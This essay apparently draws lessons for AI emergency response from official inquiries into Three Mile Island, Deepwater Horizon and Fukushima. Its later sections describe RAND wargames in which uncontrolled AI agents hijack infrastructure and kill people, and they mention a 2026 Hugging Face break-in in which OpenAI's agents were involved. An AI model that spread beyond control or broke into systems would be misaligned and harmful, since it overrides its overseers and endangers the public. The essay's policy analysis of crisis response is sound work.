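There have been too few real AI emergencies to show which arrangements between governments and labs work under pressure. But official inquiries have recorded what officials knew, and when, in older emergencies where governments depended on companies for technical facts. In the Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima accidents, officials had to make urgent decisions about equipment that only a company could inspect.

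### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Some temperature readings from the core were so high that staff dismissed them as faulty. About half the core melted, but nobody confirmed this for years.

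The owner, Metropolitan Edison, therefore could not have given officials an accurate account even if it had been completely candid. Its first call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, went to an answering service. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that morning that everything was under control, then complained in the afternoon that the company had given him conflicting information.

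Two days later, the NRC itself made a serious mistake. A helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant's vent. At headquarters, an NRC employee had just calculated that a suspected release would produce the same level on the ground. His colleagues took the reading as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate people. The match was a coincidence, and they would have learned this if they had asked where the helicopter had been flying.

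*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that NRC officials soon tried to withdraw the advice. The NRC's chairman assured Governor Richard Thornburgh that he did not need to evacuate anyone, but suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside, and soon afterwards advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left the area, many times the number he had advised to go.

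That weekend, NRC staff feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. They had calculated that radiation was splitting water and releasing enough oxygen for an explosion. In fact, the vessel held so much hydrogen that the oxygen recombined with it as fast as it formed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) attributed the errors to staff working under extreme pressure on problems they had never analysed before. Meanwhile, officials hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for areas within 10 and 20 miles of the plant.

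Thornburgh had asked for a single expert he could rely on. President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, and the White House set up direct telephone lines to the site and the governor. Thornburgh now had one well-informed adviser instead of several conflicting ones. But the President's Commission found that the state essentially stopped giving local officials useful information once Denton arrived. Worried residents flooded county emergency offices with calls about the bubble, and the head of the state's emergency agency was no longer invited to the governor's briefings.

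After the accident, the NRC installed dedicated lines to reactor control rooms. It also expanded its resident inspector programme, which it had begun shortly before, until at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant. The lines fixed the problem of the answering service. The inspectors' effect is harder to judge, because the United States has had no comparable reactor accident since, and the industry changed its training and equipment at the same time.

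A later case suggests that inspectors can miss a serious danger nearby. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the corrosion spread. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about the lid's condition.

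### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and sank two days later. BP's well, about a mile underwater, leaked oil for 87 days. Two draft staff papers for the presidential inquiry describe how widely estimates of the flow varied. The first is *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

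| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels of oil a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 | None published |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, an environmental group | 5,000–20,000 | Satellite images |
| 28 April | US government | 5,000 | A scientist's rough calculation |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | 26,500 | A Coast Guard map of the slick |
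| 13 May | Three academics, working separately | 10,000–50,000, from one of two leaks | A 30-second video |
| 27 May | US government | 12,000–25,000 | Several methods, as a minimum |
| 15 June | US government | 35,000–60,000 | Video, sonar and pressure readings |
| 2 August | US government | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings at the capped well |

The government's figure of 5,000 barrels a day came from a one-page document that a federal scientist had emailed, unasked, to a colleague in the response. He judged by eye that oil was leaving the broken pipe at 15 centimetres a second, and assumed that the opening was 40 centimetres wide and that half the mixture was oil. But he thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would give about 2,400 to 10,000 barrels a day, and he left out the second leak. He had meant to warn officials that 1,000 was much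 too low, but his rough figure remained the official estimate for a month.

It lasted partly because BP controlled the evidence. The academics published their estimates within a day of BP's first video release, and BP responded that nobody could measure the flow accurately. On 1 May, BP had asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to do work that would have included measuring the flow, but it cancelled that work to concentrate on placing a dome over the leak.

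BP also misled Congress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted in its 2013 guilty plea that a senior executive had withheld documents and manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller, while its engineers were producing much higher figures. The SEC (2012), the US financial regulator, alleged that BP's internal data showed possible flow rates as high as 146,000 barrels a day. BP paid $525 million to settle that case.

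By 23 April, however, the Coast Guard had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. Officials said publicly that they were preparing for the worst case but never gave the number. Commission staff heard that the White House budget office had refused a federal agency's request to publish its worst-case projections. The public and the outside scientists who might have helped saw only the low figure.

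Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, insisted that the poor numbers had not affected it. Science News' *Poor initial Gulf spill numbers did ‘not impact’ response* reports that Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, was sceptical. Allen may have been right about the surface clean-up, but the evidence suggests that the poor numbers did affect work on the well.

In late May, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's head of engineering later told investigators that the method was unlikely to work at flows above 15,000 barrels a day. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Stopping the Spill*, a BP engineer told a senior official on the first day that the limit was 13,000. The official answered that a government team was about to publish a minimum flow estimate of 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead,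 and three attempts failed.

BP thought the attempt had probably failed because the mud escaped through damaged parts of the well's casing. If so, sealing the top could force oil out through the seabed, so BP and the government put aside the idea of capping the well. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the attempt failed because the oil was flowing too fast. BP did not have the eventual cap ready in May, so the low estimate may not have caused the whole delay. But at 55,000 barrels a day, each extra week released about 385,000 barrels, minus whatever ships collected.

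Independent measurements eventually replaced the guesses. On 31 May, a Woods Hole team measured the leaks with sonar, and its refined estimate was 59,200 barrels a day. One of the two staff papers credits a pressure sensor with the accurate top of the government's June range, but the other says the sensor was probably malfunctioning. Better sensors on the cap then provided the August figure. The *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) supported a range of about 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day.

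BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials also had to learn enough to know what to ask for. At first the drilling regulator had four or five employees in Houston, and one missed more than half of the meetings he was supposed to attend. When superiors asked two of the regulator's staff what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. From May, the government brought in scientists from national laboratories, and in June it set up a formal process for requesting data and reviewing BP's plans.

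This preparation proved useful in July, when BP was ready to close a new cap. Two hours before the planned test, Exxon and Shell warned of risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Some officials thought the two companies had a conflict of interest as BP's competitors, but Allen delayed the test for a day while other experts checked the risks and judged them manageable.

BP and the government had also agreed beforehand what each result would mean. Pressure below 6,000 pounds per square inch would point to a serious leak underground, and BP would reopen the well within six hours. The test would run for 24 hours if the pressure was between 6,000 and 7,500, and for 48 hours if it was higher. The reading was just over 6,600. Within an hour and a half, the government's science advisers agreed that oil was leaking and BP should reopen the well. Admiral Kevin Cook reminded the decision-makers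 that they had agreed to allow 24 hours for exactly this result, so they kept the well shut overnight.

That night Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, modelled the oil reservoir from a phone photograph of the pressure curve. He used a flow rate of 55,000 barrels a day and found that the reservoir had lost more oil than expected, which explained the low pressure without a leak. With the old figure of 5,000, the reservoir would have looked much fuller and a leak more likely. The next morning BP presented its own explanation, and the well stayed shut.

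### Fukushima, 2011

The Japanese prime minister's office set up an emergency response office within four minutes of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, part of the government inquiry's final report. But the tsunami that followed cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which deprived officials of much of the information they needed.

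The official plan relied on an emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant, but the centre lost most of its communications and had poor protection against radiation. The nuclear regulator's inspectors left the plant within a day, and the colleagues who replaced them soon left too. Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his staff therefore depended on representatives of TEPCO, the plant's operator, who often knew little more than they did.

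Kan could not find out why workers had not released pressure from a reactor, so on 12 March he flew to the plant to ask. That afternoon a hydrogen explosion wrecked a reactor building, and officials in Tokyo saw it on television before TEPCO could explain it. The government widened the evacuation zone from 3 to 10 and then 20 kilometres in less than a day, without reliable information about the reactors.

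Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* reports that Kan's staff complained of inadequate information from the responsible ministry and the regulators as well as from TEPCO. Government agencies had computer forecasts of where radiation might spread, but the leaders deciding on the evacuation did not receive them in time, and some residents fled into more contaminated areas.

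The conflict between Kan and TEPCO peaked on the night of 14 March, when ministers understood the company's president to be asking to withdraw everyone from the plant. TEPCO later said it had meant only some of the workers. Before dawn, Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters and set up a joint response office there. He discovered that the company had a live video link to the plant.

The joint office let ministers and regulators question TEPCO's engineers directly, and it helped coordinate the soldiers and firefighters who sprayed water on the reactor buildings. But three reactors had already melted down by the time it opened, so it is impossible to say how much damage an earlier office would have prevented.

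Close contact with politicians can also cause harm. On 12 March, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told the plant manager to stop cooling a reactor with seawater, because Kan had not yet approved it. The manager pretended to obey and kept pumping.

Ten years later, a private review commission was not convinced that Japan had learned enough. The International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* describes weak command in the prime minister's office and poor cooperation between politicians and scientists recurring in the government's response to Covid-19. A joint office created during one emergency may solve the immediate problem without leaving officials better prepared for the next emergency.

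### Exercises about AI crises

Since real cases are scarce, several organisations have asked officials and experts to act out imaginary ones. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players acted as senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts.

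In the scenario, hackers of unknown origin take over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that have spread around the world and that nobody controls.

In the first round, the players most wanted to know who was responsible, because they favoured confronting China if it had attacked but needed its help if they had to contain an AI agent. Confronting China would also mean preparing for it to move against Taiwan. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They leaned towards more aggressive action because they feared further attacks.

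In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none was sure how. Players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, a plan for shutting down selected systems and a private channel to China. Many noted that most AI talent worked in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with the labs.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far less destructive than the exercise's scenario, but it suggests the players' main problem was realistic. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved, whereas the players learned what had happened at a planned point in the exercise.

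The exercise's biggest weakness as a test of information gaps is that none of the listed players came from a frontier lab, and an expert with no stake in the outcome briefed them and answered their questions. Nobody played a chief executive who thought the danger was exaggerated, or a rival company giving a warning. The exercise could show what officials wanted to know, but not whether they would believe that information if it came from a lab.

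The format has other limits. Each run lasted two hours, with light role-play and no preparation. RAND chose many players for their interest or experience in AI policy, and the researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control. Players could ask for new capabilities without paying for them, so their list does not show which would work best. Rich Girven of RAND describes the field as "still largely speculative". RAND plans further runs in which players may have some of the capabilities they lacked, and these should be more informative.

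Other exercises have used different scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents facilitators' insights from 43 games about competition to build advanced AI, in which aligning corporate and national interests was repeatedly difficult. But running more games does not make a scenario more likely, and players may repeat assumptions that the designers built in.

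A better test for labs and governments would give one player private facts about a model and a financial reason to play down its dangers. Another player could represent a competitor with a partial report. Some groups could have a government tester or response rules agreed in advance, and others neither. Because the designers would know the true danger, they could compare how often each kind of group made the right decision.

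### Which lessons carry over

The oil spill's clearest lesson is that officials should obtain their own measurements early. This applies well to a reported jailbreak, because anyone with the prompts and access to the model can rerun them, much as the academics could study BP's video. It applies less well to a model that only a lab's employees use, because outsiders may have nothing to observe, whereas the oil reached the surface.

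Timing is also harder with AI. The well's flow fell by only about 15% in 12 weeks, so scientists could take good measurements in July and work back to April. A lab may change its safeguards within weeks or deactivate a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Regulators would need the power to make a lab preserve the model, its safeguards and the relevant logs as soon as a serious report arrives. Without a stored copy, later tests might examine a different system, though the copy would need protection from theft.

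Resident inspectors are harder to copy at AI labs, because a reactor stays in one place and engineers know in broad terms how it can fail. Government staff posted to a lab could read logs and ask questions, but a model's most dangerous ability may be one that its maker has not discovered. Three Mile Island is the closest parallel, because the operators misunderstood what was happening. Inspectors who only passed on the operators' explanation would have repeated the mistake. It would have been more useful to report the strange temperature readings and insist that someone explain them.

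Direct lines and joint offices do not depend on the technology, so governments and labs could set them up now. They would reduce the kind of confusion about who said what that arose on the calls before the June 2026 shutdown. But a direct line can also pass on incorrect figures quickly, so the people at each end need to know how to check them. They also need to keep other agencies informed, which officials at Three Mile Island failed to do.

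The rules agreed before the July well test may be the easiest to adapt. Before a model's release, a lab and government testers could agree on how to respond to a later jailbreak report. If weaker public models matched the jailbroken model's results, the lab would keep the model online while working on a repair. If the jailbroken model clearly outperformed them on dangerous tasks, the lab would suspend access. If the comparison was unclear, there would be a 24-hour pause and further tests.

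Such rules would not cover an ability that nobody had thought to measure, and BP's engineers understood wells much better than anyone understands frontier models. A lab and a government might also fail to agree on the thresholds, but they would at least discover the disagreement weeks before a release, when they still had time to run more tests.
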